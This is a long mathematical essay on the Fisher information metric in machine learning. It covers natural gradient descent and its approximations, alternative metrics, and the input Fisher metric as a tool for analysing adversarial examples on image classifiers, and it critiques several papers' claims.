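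The theorem also compares only Riemannian metrics, so it does not apply to the maximum norm. It covers a single distribution over outcomes, whereas a classifier has one for every input, and it does not determine how to weight the inputs in the average that defines F.

These two arguments alone give no reason to expect faster training. Martens notes that the geometric account does not explain why a natural gradient step should lower the loss more than a well-scaled plain gradient step.

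### What a finite step loses

The independence from parametrisation is also exact only for infinitely small steps, as the previous section showed for a cost of one variable. Song and colleagues analyse the loss of invariance as an error in solving a differential equation. Natural gradient descent with infinitely small steps follows the same curve in every parametrisation. The usual update is a forward Euler step, which moves in a straight line along the curve's initial direction, but a line that is straight in one parametrisation may be curved in another. The resulting error shrinks only in proportion to the step size, and in practice the learning rate is often close to 1, far from infinitely small. Martens bounds the discrepancy between two parametrisations and finds that it disappears when they are related linearly.

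Song and colleagues propose two fixes. One, the midpoint method, takes half a step, recomputes the metric and the gradient there, and then uses them to take the full step from the starting point. For the loss (x − 1)², starting at x = 2 with a learning rate of 0.05, an ordinary natural gradient step leads to x = 1.9 when computed in x and 1.90125 when computed in √x. With the midpoint method, the results are 1.905 and 1.90492, a gap about sixteen times smaller.

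The other repair is to move along a *geodesic*, the counterpart of a straight line in a curved space. An exact geodesic step is independent of the parametrisation at any step size, but for most models it is too hard to compute. Song and colleagues therefore add a second-order correction to the usual step. A faster version estimates the current direction from the previous step, so each update needs only one multiplication by F⁻¹.

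They report faster training of deep networks and faster reinforcement learning with these methods, and credit the improved invariance. But a more accurate solver also follows the ideal curve more closely, which does not necessarily make training faster. In the one-variable example with a learning rate of 0.5, an ordinary step in x lands exactly on the minimum, while the midpoint step stops at 1.5.

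### The Fisher matrix as an approximate Hessian

Martens offers a different explanation for the method's success. Near the current weights, approximate the loss by

loss(θ + δ) ≈ loss(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀBδ

where B describes the curvature. The minimum of the right-hand side is at δ = −B⁻¹g. Newton's method uses the Hessian for B. Plain gradient descent amounts to choosing a multiple of the identity large enough for the most sharply curved direction, which makes it slow everywhere else. For the loss ½(100a² + b²), a safe plain step of one hundredth of the gradient removes all of the error in a but only 1% of the error in b. The step with the correct B removes both at once.

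The Fisher matrix is often a good B. The *generalised Gauss–Newton matrix* is the average of J_fᵀ H J_f, where J_f contains the derivatives of the logits and H contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. It includes the curvature of the loss function but ignores the curvature of the network. For softmax outputs with cross-entropy loss, H has pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ elsewhere. Since H doesn't depend on the correct label, averaging over the classifier's own labels gives the same result as using the real ones, and the Gauss–Newton matrix equals F. Martens proves the same equality for other standard pairs of output distribution and loss, including squared error with Gaussian noise.

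Unlike the Hessian, the Gauss–Newton matrix never has a negative eigenvalue. A negative eigenvalue makes the quadratic approximation decrease without limit in some direction, so it has no minimum to step to. Martens also reports that several research groups found that the Gauss–Newton matrix works much better than the Hessian for neural networks, but he leaves the full explanation as an open question.

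On this account, the choice of F depends on the loss. The review *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) observes that nearly all applications of the natural gradient use objectives closely tied to the KL divergence, and that the method behaves very much like Newton's method near the optimum. Cross-entropy training is one example. If the loss were unrelated to the output distribution, F would still be independent of the parametrisation, but we would have no reason to expect it to resemble the loss's curvature.

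Another argument for the method is statistical. Amari showed that, under certain conditions, natural gradient descent on a stream of random examples eventually estimates the parameters with the lowest possible variance. Martens shows that this advantage is limited, because on a quadratic loss, ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate converges just as fast in the long run if the successive weights are averaged. The curvature matrix still helps the optimiser recover from a poor starting point, which can matter more when training stops early.

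The quadratic approximation fails over long distances, and F⁻¹ lengthens steps in directions where F has small eigenvalues. Suppose F has eigenvalues 1 and 0.0001, and the derivatives along the two eigenvectors are 1 and 0.01. The natural gradient is then (1, 100), so the direction with the smaller derivative dominates the step. *Damping* replaces F by F + λI. With λ = 0.01, the step becomes (0.99, 0.99), whereas lowering the learning rate would shrink both components of (1, 100) by the same factor. Martens reports that damped updates made much more progress in practice than undamped ones, even when the undamped ones had the best possible scale. But λI corresponds to Euclidean length in the current coordinates, so damping brings back some of the dependence on parametrisation that the Fisher metric was meant to remove.

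### The true and the "empirical" Fisher matrix

Many programs replace F with a matrix that is easier to compute. During training, backpropagation already computes the gradient for each example's correct label. The *empirical Fisher matrix* averages ssᵀ over these correct labels, whereas F averages over labels drawn from the classifier's own probabilities.

The Fisher matrix F and the empirical matrix can differ greatly. For the two-class classifier, an input contributes p(1 − p)xxᵀ to F and (1 − p)²xxᵀ to the empirical matrix, where p is the probability of the correct class. The factors are 0.0099 and 0.98 if the classifier is confidently wrong, with p = 0.01, and 0.0099 and 0.0001 if it is confidently right, with p = 0.99. The Fisher matrix therefore weights these two inputs equally, while the empirical matrix gives almost all the weight to the misclassified one.

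Martens shows the consequence with a single parameter θ and the loss ½θ², which arises from fitting the mean of a Gaussian to one observation at zero. The true Fisher matrix is 1, so each update multiplies θ by 1 − α and the error shrinks steadily. The empirical Fisher matrix is θ², the square of the gradient, so the update becomes θ ← θ − α/θ, and the steps grow larger as θ approaches the optimum at zero. With α = 0.1, for example, one update moves θ from 0.1 to −0.9.

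Several popular optimisers, including RMSProp and Adam, keep a running estimate of the diagonal of the empirical matrix, but they divide the gradient by its square root. In Martens's example that would make every step the same size, α, whatever the gradient, as in the fast gradient sign method. The square root prevents the runaway steps, and it also means these optimisers don't apply F⁻¹g, even approximately. The empirical matrix still transforms correctly under a change of parameters, so Martens's example is further evidence that invariance alone is a weak reason for choosing a metric.

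### Networks with more weights than data

The Fisher matrix of a large network usually has no inverse. Each training input adds at most nine to its rank when there are ten classes, so the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 give a rank of at most 450,000. A network with ten million weights therefore has at least 9.5 million independent directions in which a step has Fisher length zero, so F is not, strictly speaking, a metric on the network's weights.

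A common remedy is the *pseudoinverse*, which picks the shortest of the steps that fit the equations equally well. Length here is Euclidean, so this remedy relies on the Euclidean metric just as damping does. A theorem in *Information-Induced Training Geometry* (Li, 2026) implies that no rule that treats all coordinates alike can extend a metric from the directions that the data reveal to all the others without an extra reference metric. To first order, the choice of reference metric does not affect the network's outputs for the training inputs, because the steps differ only in directions that leave those outputs unchanged. But it can change the outputs for any other input, including perturbed versions of the training images.

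The size of F is a separate obstacle. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of F has a trillion entries. K-FAC, which Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015, avoids building this matrix. For a single example, the layer's gradient is the outer product of its inputs a and the derivatives b with respect to its outputs. The layer's block of F is therefore an average of Kronecker products (aaᵀ) ⊗ (bbᵀ), in which every entry of one matrix multiplies a full copy of the other. K-FAC replaces this average of products with the product of the two averages and ignores interactions between layers. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so K-FAC only has to invert two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices for this layer. *Sven* (Bright-Thonney, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) reports that K-FAC takes roughly two to three times as much computation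 as ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

For each batch, Sven computes the single change to the weights that would bring each individual example's loss as close to zero as possible, according to a linear approximation. With B examples and P weights, this requires the pseudoinverse of a B × P matrix, which is far smaller than the P × P matrix F when the batch is small. The method keeps only the strongest directions, and it becomes natural gradient descent when there are fewer weights than examples. If the examples' gradients are independent and no direction is discarded, a small step shrinks each example's loss by the same fraction, so the loss falls exponentially.

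The measured benefit is more modest. Bright-Thonney and colleagues tested Sven on small regression, classification and language-modelling tasks and found it competitive with Adam, K-FAC and Muon, an optimiser that sets all the singular values of each gradient matrix to one. Parity on small tasks in the developers' own tests is weak evidence that the more elaborate geometry is worth using. A straightforward implementation also needs much more memory. The efficient version avoids most of this but cannot be used with some common designs, such as networks with batch normalisation. Bright-Thonney and colleagues still describe Adam as the dominant optimiser for deep learning.

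Nouy and Somacal (2026), in *Natural gradient descent with momentum*, identify weaknesses that a better approximation of F would not fix. The natural gradient is the steepest direction only locally, random batches add errors to it, and it can get stuck in local minima, as ordinary gradient descent can. They add momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. Their four numerical examples show both improvements and limitations.

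### Wasserstein metrics

The Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, takes into account how far apart outcomes are, rather than treating them as mere labels. It measures the work needed to reshape one probability distribution into another, as if each were a pile of sand, so moving probability to a distant outcome takes more work than moving it to a nearby one. Li and Montúfar turn this distance into a Riemannian metric on distributions and pull it back to a model's parameters, so that a small change in the parameters is measured by how far it moves the distribution. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the pullback metric's matrix gives the Wasserstein natural gradient.

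A Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ shows the difference between the two metrics. Write an outcome as μ + σz, where z is a standard Gaussian variable. The derivatives of the log-probability are z/σ with respect to μ and (z² − 1)/σ with respect to σ. Their mean squares are 1/σ² and 2/σ², and the mean of their product is zero, so

Fisher length = √(dμ² + 2dσ²) / σ

For the Wasserstein length, the cheapest way to change the Gaussian moves each outcome by dμ + z dσ. The mean square of this distance is dμ² + dσ², so

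Wasserstein length = √(dμ² + dσ²)

For a Gaussian with σ = 0.1, a small shift of the mean is ten times longer under the Fisher metric than under the Wasserstein metric. The Fisher length depends on how easily one could tell the original and shifted distributions apart from samples, and a small shift is easier to detect when the Gaussian is narrow. The Wasserstein length depends only on how far the outcomes move.

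The choice affects training. Suppose we start from μ = 0 and σ = 0.1, the target has mean 0.1 and the same σ, and the loss is the KL divergence from the target to the model. Both derivatives of the loss are then −10. At the start, with a learning rate of 1 and infinitely small steps, μ and σ change at these rates:

| Descent | Rate for μ | Rate for σ |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, with parameters μ and σ | 10 | 10 |
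| Euclidean, with parameters μ and σ² | 10 | 250 |
| Fisher | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Wasserstein | 10 | 10 |

Euclidean descent gives different results for the two descriptions of the width, while Fisher and Wasserstein descent each give the same result for both. Wasserstein descent agrees with the first row because the Wasserstein length here is ordinary length in μ and σ.

All the methods widen the Gaussian at first, although its width is already correct, because a wider one puts more probability on the distant target. Fisher descent widens it least relative to how far it moves the mean. It also adapts to the scale of the problem. If every length is a hundred times larger, Fisher descent moves the mean at a rate of 10 towards a target 10 away, which is the same fraction of the distance as before. Wasserstein descent slows to a rate of 0.1 and needs a much larger learning rate.

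This advantage reverses if the loss is half the squared Wasserstein distance to the target. Wasserstein descent then moves the mean straight to the target at a rate of 0.1 and leaves the width unchanged, while Fisher descent takes the same path at a rate of 0.001. Each metric suits its corresponding loss, which is consistent with Martens's view that a useful metric resembles the curvature of the loss.

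Someone has to choose the distances between a classifier's labels, because they are not obvious as they are for a Gaussian on a line. Li and Montúfar represent a finite set of outcomes as a graph whose edges have chosen lengths. Suppose cat, dog and lorry are equally likely, with an edge of length 1 from cat to dog and an edge of length 5 from dog to lorry. Their formula makes a small transfer of probability from cat to lorry about five times longer than the same transfer from cat to dog, whereas the two are equally long under the Fisher metric. The factor of five follows directly from the edge lengths, so the argument for this metric can be no stronger than the argument for those lengths. Li and Montúfar present the freedom to choose them as an advantage, since it lets a designer build prior knowledge into the learning algorithm.

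### Metrics on functions

A metric can also compare the network's outputs directly, without treating them as probabilities. The *function-space* or L2 metric measures a change of the weights by the average squared change in the output over the data:

Gᵢⱼ = average over x of (∂f(x)/∂θᵢ)(∂f(x)/∂θⱼ)

The L2 metric on a model's outputs matches the Fisher metric up to a constant factor for regression with Gaussian noise of fixed variance, but not for a classifier's probabilities. Under the L2 metric, a small change in a probability has the same length whatever the probability is. Under the Fisher metric, the same change is about 16 times longer at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.5. A designer who cares about rare events would want this extra sensitivity, but one who cares about the average size of errors might not.

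Other function-space metrics measure changes in the derivatives of f as well as in its values. Nouy and Somacal use norms of this kind for networks that solve physical equations, where the equation is a guide to what to measure. They also say that the variants of natural gradient descent in the literature come from different choices of the function-space inner product.

### Almost every learning rule has a metric

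The methods discussed so far start with a metric and derive the update from it. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) instead start with an arbitrary update that lowers the loss. In *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, they show that under mild conditions there is always a metric that makes this update a natural gradient step.

The proof takes a few lines. Let y be the negative gradient of the loss and u the update. To first order, the update lowers the loss exactly when yᵀu > 0. We need a symmetric positive definite matrix M with Mu = y, because then u = M⁻¹y. Choose vectors v₁, v₂ and so on that span all the directions perpendicular to u, and set

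M = yyᵀ/(yᵀu) + Σ vᵢvᵢᵀ

Multiplying M by u gives y from the first term and zero from the others, as required. For any nonzero vector a,

aᵀMa = (aᵀy)²/(yᵀu) + Σ (aᵀvᵢ)²

No term is negative. The sum over the vᵢ is zero only if a is a multiple of u, and in that case aᵀy is not zero. So M is positive definite.

Suppose the gradient is (3, 1), and a crude rule leaves the steeper first coordinate alone and changes only the second, giving the update u = (0, −1). Then y = (−3, −1) and yᵀu = 1. With v = (1, 0), the matrix M has rows (10, 3) and (3, 1), and M⁻¹ times the gradient is (0, 1), which is −u, so the crude rule is natural gradient descent under this metric. Doubling v gives a different metric with the same update, so the update doesn't determine the metric.

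Shoji and colleagues acknowledge that earlier mathematicians had proved much of this for continuous motion. They add that every metric that works has the form above, and they extend the result to discrete steps, provided that the loss is smooth and the learning rate is small enough. They also allow temporary increases in the loss by replacing it with its average over a window of time. As an example, they find a metric for feedback alignment, a proposed model of learning in the brain that replaces part of backpropagation with fixed random connections.

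They conclude that the gradient is fundamental to all learning processes, but the proof supports a weaker claim. It constructs M from the gradient and the update after both are known, so the existence of M adds nothing to the fact that the update lowers the loss. A metric chosen in advance is far more restrictive, because G⁻¹ has to map every possible gradient linearly to a step.

For example, sign descent takes the step (−1, −1) when the gradient is (3, 1). The construction, with v = (1, −1), gives a metric with rows (3.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 1.25) that produces this step. But the gradient (1, 3) has the same sign step, and no single invertible matrix can map both gradients onto the same line. Sign descent is therefore natural gradient descent at each point taken separately, under a metric that has to change whenever the loss does.

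One result in the paper does measure something about an update. Among all the metrics that fit it, Shoji and colleagues find the one whose largest and smallest eigenvalues have the lowest ratio. If the update makes an angle ψ with the negative gradient, that ratio is

(1 + |sin ψ|) / (1 − |sin ψ|)

The smallest condition number a metric can have and still produce a given update is 1 for plain gradient descent, and it grows without limit as the update approaches a right angle to the gradient. In the previous section, the metric with diagonal entries 9 and 1 turned the gradient (3, 1) by 53 degrees. The formula gives 9 for that angle, which is that metric's condition number, so no metric with a smaller condition number could have produced the same step.

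Calling a method "natural gradient descent" therefore conveys little unless there is a reason for choosing the metric that doesn't depend on the updates it produces. Chentsov's invariance and a resemblance to the curvature of the loss are both such reasons. Likewise, any perturbation of a classifier's input that raises the loss to first order is the steepest one under some metric on images, so the existence of such a metric cannot explain why the perturbation fools the classifier.

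## The Fisher metric on the input space

A network's output probabilities define a metric on its inputs, called the *input Fisher metric*. Two similar images are close under this metric if the network gives them nearly the same probabilities, however much their pixels differ. The metric does not depend on any particular attack, so the objection that every damaging perturbation is the steepest one under some metric does not apply to it.

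### From output probabilities to inputs

Hold the weights fixed and let ∇log pᵢ be the gradient of log pᵢ with respect to the input x. The metric at x is

G_x = Σᵢ pᵢ (∇log pᵢ)(∇log pᵢ)ᵀ

This is the formula for the parameter Fisher metric with input derivatives in place of weight derivatives. It has no average over inputs, so each input x has its own matrix G_x. For a small step d, the KL divergence between the output distributions at x and x + d is about ½dᵀG_x d, by the same expansion as before.

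Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, build the same matrix in two stages. The Fisher metric on the logits is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input, so that a step d moves the logits by Jd. Measuring d by the movement it causes in the logits gives the pullback metric

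G_x = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

The two formulas agree because ∇log pᵢ = Jᵀ(eᵢ − p), where eᵢ has a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. The average of (eᵢ − p)(eᵢ − p)ᵀ over i, weighted by pᵢ, is diag(p) − ppᵀ.

If u = Jd is the list of changes in the logits, then

dᵀG_x d = Σ pᵢuᵢ² − (Σ pᵢuᵢ)²

which is the variance of those changes when each class counts in proportion to its probability. Take the classifier from the first section, with probabilities 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for horse. A step that raises only the cat logit by 0.1 has squared length 0.01 × 0.665 × 0.335 = 0.0022, so its length is 0.047. A step that raises all three logits by 0.1 has length zero, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

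### Most directions have length zero

The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ sends the all-ones vector to p − p = 0. *The Geometry of Manifold Learning* (Novelli, Tron and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the matrix sends only multiples of this vector to zero, so with C classes its rank is C − 1, and the rank of G_x can't be higher. *Model-centric Data Manifold* (Grementieri and Fioresi, 2021) points out how low this bound is for ordinary image classifiers. A handwritten digit has 784 pixels, but with ten classes at most nine independent directions have positive length. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values and 1,000 classes, at least 149,529 independent directions have length zero.

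Averaging over inputs can raise the rank of the parameter Fisher matrix, but G_x describes a single input, so its rank is always too low for it to be a true metric on images.

Moving in a direction of length zero is guaranteed to leave the output unchanged only for infinitely small steps. Suppose a score is x₁x₂ and we start at (1, 1). The gradient there is (1, 1), so the direction (1, −1) has length zero. A step of (0.1, −0.1) lowers the score from 1 to 0.99, and a step of (1, −1) lowers it to 0. To keep the output constant, we have to recompute the direction as we move.

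The rank can also fall below C − 1. Rounding errors make it hard to count the zero eigenvalues of a computed matrix, so Grementieri and Fioresi tracked the sum of the eigenvalues during training. It fell late in training, which they took as a reason to expect that the rank was no longer the same at every input. But the sum also falls when a network becomes more confident. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so diag(p) − ppᵀ keeps rank C − 1 at any level of confidence. The rank of G_x can therefore drop only through J, when some combination of the differences between logits no longer changes to first order with the input.

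### Surfaces of constant output

If we start at an image and move only in directions of length zero, we stay on a surface where the network's output is constant. Contour lines on a map are the two-dimensional case, with height in place of the output. Away from exceptional points, exactly one such surface passes through each image. A division of a space into surfaces like these is called a *foliation*, and the surfaces are its *leaves*. For ten classes of handwritten digits, the leaves have 775 dimensions wherever G_x has rank nine.

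Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022), in *Canonical foliations of neural networks*, drew the leaves for small networks with two inputs. The leaves were almost straight for a network that had learned the logical function OR. They are perfectly flat whenever the score is linear in the input. The leaves curved for a network that had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. The curvature was highest near the centre of the square, at about (0.5, 0.5), where J vanished at one point.

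At a point where the score's gradient is zero, every direction has Fisher length zero, even if the decision boundary is very near. For example, the score (x₁ − ½)(½ − x₂) has the right sign for XOR at all four corners of the unit square. Its gradient is zero at the centre, so G_x is zero there too, although the decision boundary passes through the centre.

Grementieri and Fioresi moved along the constant-output surfaces of a network trained on handwritten digits. They started from a test image, chose a random direction and, at each step, kept only the component with zero Fisher length. The digit gradually turned into noise, while the network kept assigning it to the same class with high confidence. This is the reverse of an adversarial example, in which a barely visible change to the image changes the network's answer. Images that are close under the input Fisher metric therefore produce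 similar outputs but can look very different to people, and images that look alike can be far apart under the metric.

The directions at right angles to a constant-output surface, in the Euclidean sense, change the output. Grementieri and Fioresi study the surfaces these directions form, which have at most nine dimensions for ten classes. Within one linear piece of a ReLU network, J is constant, so these surfaces are parallel flat sheets. Grementieri and Fioresi conjecture that all real digits, including test images, lie on a single sheet that continues from piece to piece. To test this, they moved from one digit towards another in steps of 0.1, using only directions within the sheet. They could connect pairs of clean digits, and the examples they show took at most 5,000 steps. When they started from a noisy image, they had not reached a clean digit after 10,000 steps.

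The mathematics supports this conjecture less than the experiments do. Novelli and colleagues prove that for almost all weights, the directions of the sheets jump at the boundaries between linear pieces. To get around this, they assign no directions on the boundaries, which have zero volume, and prove that a foliation then exists. But no sheet of this foliation crosses a boundary, and paths of thousands of steps probably cross many, since even an image and its fast-gradient-sign version can lie on different linear pieces.

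### Fisher length as the goal or as the limit

Fisher length can enter the search for a perturbation as the quantity to maximise or as the budget.

Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, maximise it. They look for the step of Euclidean length ε that changes the output distribution most, which to second order means making dᵀG_x d as large as possible. A Lagrange multiplier λ gives the condition

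G_x d = λd

so d must be an eigenvector of G_x. Its squared Fisher length is then λε², which is largest for the top eigenvalue. An eigenvector fixes a line but not which way to move along it, so the attack chooses the sign that raises the loss. We can call the result the *spectral step*.

Building G_x is impractical for large images, but the attack only needs to multiply it by vectors. With gᵢ = ∇log pᵢ, the product with a vector d is G_x d = Σ pᵢ(gᵢᵀd)gᵢ. The attack starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by G_x and rescales it, which turns the vector towards the top eigenvector.

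If Fisher length is the budget instead, we maximise the rise in the loss, gᵀd, while keeping dᵀG_x d at or below ε². The solution points along the natural gradient on inputs, G_x⁻¹g. G_x is singular, so we use its pseudoinverse or add damping. The loss depends on the image only through the network's output, so moving in a direction of Fisher length zero doesn't change it to first order. We can add a step of any size in such a direction without using any of the budget, so a Fisher budget doesn't limit the Euclidean size of a perturbation. If the score is 3x₁ + 4x₂, for example, adding (400, −300) to a step leaves its Fisher length and its effect on the loss unchanged.

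In practice, the attacker has to add a limit on the perturbation's size. *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the natural gradient when an attacker can see only a network's output probabilities and has to estimate gradients from them. The natural gradient would magnify errors in those estimates, so the method damps an approximation of G_x by adding γI, with γ = 0.01. If a step's length in the damped metric is at most ε, its Euclidean length is at most ε/√γ, which is 10ε here. The method also projects each perturbation back into an ℓ∞ budget on the pixels, and that budget determines which perturbations count as small.

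A small example shows how far the directions of the gradient and the natural gradient can differ. Suppose a classifier has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and its logits are log 2 for cat, 4x₁ for dog and x₂ for lorry. At the input (0, 0), the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the correct answer is cat, the gradient of the loss is (1, 0.25), and G_x has rows (3, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.1875). The natural gradient is therefore (0.5, 2). The table compares steps in each direction.

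| Direction | Rise in loss per unit of Euclidean length | Fisher length per unit of Euclidean length | Rise in loss per unit of Fisher length | Euclidean length needed to change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (0.97, 0.24) | 1.03 | 1.65 | 0.63 | 0.179 |
| Spectral step (1.00, −0.09) | 0.97 | 1.74 | 0.56 | 0.174 |
| Natural gradient (0.24, 0.97) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.714 |

Each direction is best by the measure that defines it. The first three columns describe infinitely small steps, and the last uses the exact logits. The shortest change that switches the classifier's output to "dog" is 0.173 along x₁, and the spectral step comes closest to it. The natural gradient step has to be about four times as long because it raises the dog and lorry logits equally, and raising the lorry logit requires a large change in x₂.

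### With two classes, the direction is the ordinary gradient

The difference disappears when there are only two classes. Let s be the score, w its gradient with respect to the input, and p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)) the probability of the correct class. The metric is then

G_x = p(1 − p)wwᵀ

This matrix has rank one, and its only eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is w. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − p)w, which lies on the same line. The natural gradient does too, whether we use the pseudoinverse or damping. With damping it is

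(G_x + γI)⁻¹g = −(1 − p)w / (p(1 − p)‖w‖² + γ)

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. The metric affects only the size of the step.

This holds for any two-class network, because w can be the gradient of a nonlinear score at x. One attack in the XOR experiments of Tron and colleagues recomputes the top eigenvector after a first step, so it takes two ordinary gradient steps of fixed length. If it beats a single step, the gain comes from recomputing the gradient, which doesn't require a Fisher metric.

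The norm used to bound the perturbation d can still change which direction maximises its Fisher length. With two classes, this length is √(p(1 − p)) times |wᵀd|, so maximising it under an ℓ∞ bound gives the fast gradient sign step.

### A small eigenvalue does not mean a distant boundary

The top eigenvalue of G_x measures how quickly the output can change at x, so Zhao and colleagues treat it as a measure of local vulnerability. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages the eigenvalue, or its reciprocal, over a dataset to score a network's robustness. The paper describes a region where the network is highly confident as "stable and robust" because the eigenvalue there is small.

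We can check this exactly in a linear two-class model with weights w = (3, 4), so ‖w‖ = 5 and the top eigenvalue is 25p(1 − p). The eigenvalue is 6.25 on the decision boundary, where p = 0.5, and 0.25 at an input where p = 0.99. The score at that input is log 99 = 4.60, so the boundary is 4.60/5 = 0.92 away. In this example, the eigenvalue is smaller farther from the boundary, as a measure of vulnerability should be.

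Multiplying the logits by ten leaves every classification unchanged, so the boundary is still 0.92 away. At the same input, the score rises to 46 and 1 − p is about 10⁻²⁰. The eigenvalue falls to 2500p(1 − p), or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. Its reciprocal, Zhang and colleagues' measure of robustness, rises from about 4 to about 4 × 10¹⁶, although exactly the same perturbations change the classification.

| Logits | p | Top eigenvalue | Distance to the boundary |
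|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by ten | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| Original | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Multiplied by ten | 1 − 10⁻²⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.92 |

Dividing the logits by ten lowers the eigenvalue as well, because it makes w shorter. For a linear model with score s at distance r from the boundary, ‖w‖ = |s|/r, so the eigenvalue is λ = s²p(1 − p)/r². Since s²p(1 − p) is never more than about 0.44, the boundary must be within about 0.66/√λ. A large eigenvalue therefore guarantees that the boundary is near, but a small one can occur at any distance.

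Zhang and colleagues report a strong correlation between their measure and vulnerability to attack. The example doesn't contradict this, since networks trained in similar ways may have logits of similar scale. It does mean that the correlation depends on something outside the metric. They also rank network designs theoretically by bounding the size of J, but multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes J ten times larger without moving any boundary. (Their bound on the top eigenvalue itself, max pₖ(1 − pₖ) times the squared norm of J, lacks a factor of 2. If two equally likely logits are themselves the inputs, the eigenvalue is 0.5 and the stated bound is 0.25.)

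The same reasoning applies to the networks that Nayebi and Ganguli trained to have many saturated units, whose outputs barely change when their inputs change slightly. They followed a straight line from an image of one class to an image of another and measured the Fisher length of each small step. In the saturated networks, this length was almost zero along most of the line, with sharp peaks where the predicted class changed. In ordinary networks, it varied more smoothly. Nayebi and Ganguli suggest that the flat stretches probably protect the network against attacks that follow gradients.

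Multiplying logits by ten also produces flat stretches and sharp peaks. On the way to the boundary in the linear model, the Fisher length per unit of movement rises from 0.50 to 2.5 with the original logits, and from about 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 25 with the enlarged logits. With the enlarged logits, a program that computes the loss gradient as (p − 1)w rounds p to 1 and gets a gradient of exactly zero, so a gradient attack on the loss can't start. Flatness can therefore stop an attack without making the network more robust, since an attacker who uses the gradient of the score instead still finds the boundary at 0.92.

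### Does the metric explain why small perturbations work?

Zhao and colleagues argue that the Euclidean view makes it hard to explain why a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output, and they offer the Fisher metric as an explanation. For their argument to hold, the damaging perturbation must be small, the metric at the original image must predict the damage, and a large eigenvalue of the metric must be more than another description of the network's sensitivity.

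A perturbation that changes a confident classification is large under the Fisher metric, because it must change the probabilities a lot. With two classes, a small change dp in the probability has length dp/√(p(1 − p)). Adding up these lengths from p = 0.99 to p = 0.5 gives 1.37, so every path from that input to the boundary is at least this long, whatever the network. For comparison, the whole range from 0 to 1 has length π, or 3.14. Adversarial examples are surprising because so little visible change to the pixels is enough, and that change is judged small by the Euclidean budget. Tron and colleagues describe this budget as the threshold below which a sensor, such as the human eye, would not notice the change.

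A Fisher budget also hides the differences between vulnerable and robust networks. Let p be the probability of the correct class. The largest first-order rise in the cross-entropy loss within a Fisher budget of ε is

ε√((1 − p)/p)

provided that the input can move every difference between logits independently. The formula contains no pixels and no weights. Two networks that both give the correct class a probability of 0.99 therefore allow the same rise of 0.10ε, even if one needs a hundred times as much movement in the pixels to produce it.

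The metric at the original image also gives a poor estimate of the KL divergence when the step is large enough to change the predicted class. In the linear model with p = 0.99, the approximation ½dᵀG_x d gives 0.10 for the step to the decision boundary, while the true value is 0.64. If the logits are multiplied by ten, the approximation gives about 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0.69. An attack can recompute G_x as it moves away from the original image, but then the eigenvalue at that image no longer explains why the attack succeeds.

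The large eigenvalue still needs explaining. It means that a small Euclidean step in some direction changes the output quickly. The cause must lie in the parts of the formula, mainly J. The Fisher metric is computed from J, so it doesn't explain why J has the values it does. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues offer an explanation of this kind by deriving the size of the gradients, and how it grows with the number of pixels, from the way researchers initialise networks.

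### The optimality theorem

Zhao and colleagues also present a theorem that their spectral step is optimal. They call a perturbation optimal if its length in the input space equals the length of the resulting movement in the space of output probabilities. They say that such a perturbation is not "compressed" as it passes through the network, and that this contributes to the network's vulnerability.

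But the input space here has the metric G_x, and the definition of G_x already makes these lengths equal. If J_f contains the derivatives of the probabilities and G_z is the Fisher metric on the outputs, then

dᵀG_x d = (J_f d)ᵀG_z(J_f d)

for every step d. In the linear model with w = (3, 4) and p = 0.5, the step (0.01, 0) raises the score by 0.03 and has Fisher length √0.25 × 0.03 = 0.015. It changes the probability by 0.0075, which has length 0.0075/√0.25 = 0.015 in the output space. So the step is "optimal", although it doesn't follow the eigenvector and it lowers the loss.

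The proof uses only that the eigenvalue is positive, not that it is the largest. A positive eigenvalue means the step avoids the directions of length zero, and the lengths then agree "by definition", according to the proof. The same argument would apply to the second and third eigenvectors if their eigenvalues were positive.

The theorem also assumes that J_f J_fᵀ is invertible, which is impossible if f outputs the full vector of softmax probabilities. These always sum to 1, so their changes sum to zero, and J_f J_fᵀ maps the all-ones vector to zero. Leaving out one probability can make the matrix invertible, but the conclusion still only restates the pullback. It holds for robust and vulnerable networks alike, so it can't support Zhao and colleagues' reading of the theorem as a generalisation of the linear explanation of adversarial examples.

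The Lagrange multiplier argument establishes that, to second order, no step of the same Euclidean length causes a larger KL divergence than the spectral step.

### What the metric offers in return

The metric can still be useful as a description even if it does not explain vulnerability. The gradient of the loss gives one direction for one label, while the eigenvectors of G_x give up to C − 1 perpendicular directions, which the eigenvalues rank by their effect on the output. In the cat, dog and lorry example, the eigenvalues are 3.02 and 0.17, so the network is much more sensitive in one direction than in the other. Nayebi and Ganguli made a related comparison using J alone, and found that where the answer changed, several directions became sensitive in ordinary networks but only one did in saturated networks.

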